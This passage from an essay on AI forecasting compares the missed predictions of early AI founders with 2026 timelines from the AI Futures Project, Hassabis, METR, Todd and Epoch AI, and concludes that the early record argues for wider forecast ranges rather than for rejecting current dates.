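However, a better method would not have been enough without much faster computers. By 1965 Good expected a large neural network that learned the meanings of words, but his forecast was still decades early. Computers of the 1970s would have needed to be hundreds of thousands of times faster just to run a present-day language model. Slow computers also held back chess. The machine that won in 1997 relied heavily on search, much as Simon and Newell would have expected, but it searched enormously faster than any computer of 1967 could.

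Forecasters who started from computing power did somewhat better. All three forecasts that Muehlhauser found from 1971 to 1992 started there, and two of them were Moravec's. In 1988 he expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010, which was 9 to 16 years too early, judged by written tests. Three forecasts are too few to prove much, and Moravec had twenty more years of evidence than the founders. But the results fit the view that too little computing power and the wrong method together account for most of the years by which forecasts missed. These two problems mattered as much as they did because early successes had persuaded the founders that little else was missing.

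### Should the record count against present forecasts?

In late 2026 several forecasters gave shorter timelines than any of Simon's. The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they meant a system good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks, and so be able to automate all white-collar work.

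Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7. There is good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from faster AI research to virtually all expert work, because the field's founders made a similar leap from chess and theorems to everything else.

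The group's dates have also been unstable. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their original method for setting such dates had "huge weaknesses". Even the most aggressive version of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred in November. They deserve credit for publishing this, but a model whose recent forecasts were so far off is not a strong basis for a new date.

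Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and long-standing sceptic, gives a broader reason for doubt. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026), he compares present AI with steam power, which transformed one industry after another for about two hundred years but did not suit aeroplanes. Neural networks may likewise stop solving new problems at some point, and their replacement could take decades to develop. Brooks does not claim to know when this will happen, so his argument supports wider forecast ranges but does not particularly favour a later date over an earlier one.

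Recent forecasters, by contrast, have tended to expect too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. AI did so in less than two years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Advances they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

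Epoch AI found a milder version of the same error when it scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. On a hacking test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI. Most had joined through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They still expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of only $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion.

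The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, predicting somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of their scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The group has now moved its forecast dates earlier again, and its own record is a better reason to discount them than anything Simon wrote in 1960.

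Today's forecasters also have advantages that the founders lacked. They can extrapolate from measured trends in systems that already write software and prove theorems. They give probabilities, and they find out within months whether they were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered regular feedback one of the main conditions for good expert judgement, and nobody forecasting AI in 1960 had it. The predicted dates are also too near to fit the old pattern, in which forecasters chose dates safely after the end of their own careers.

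The record of early forecasts is therefore a weak reason to assume that a current date is wrong, but a better reason to distrust narrow ranges. A computer chess champion took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted in 1957. If the same were true of the superhuman AI researcher, a wait of about a year would become about four, and it would arrive around the end of 2030. This crude estimate assumes that the remaining work mostly takes steady effort, and it would not apply if the work needed another idea on the scale of neural networks.

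These forecasts also leave out most physical work. AI could automate every office job in 2027 and still be unable to do "any work that a man can do", so Simon's forecast might remain unfulfilled even if Lifland and colleagues are right. Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher is much clearer than anything Simon offered, but it depends on what a company would prefer. Unless a company dismisses its researchers, people may still be arguing in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.
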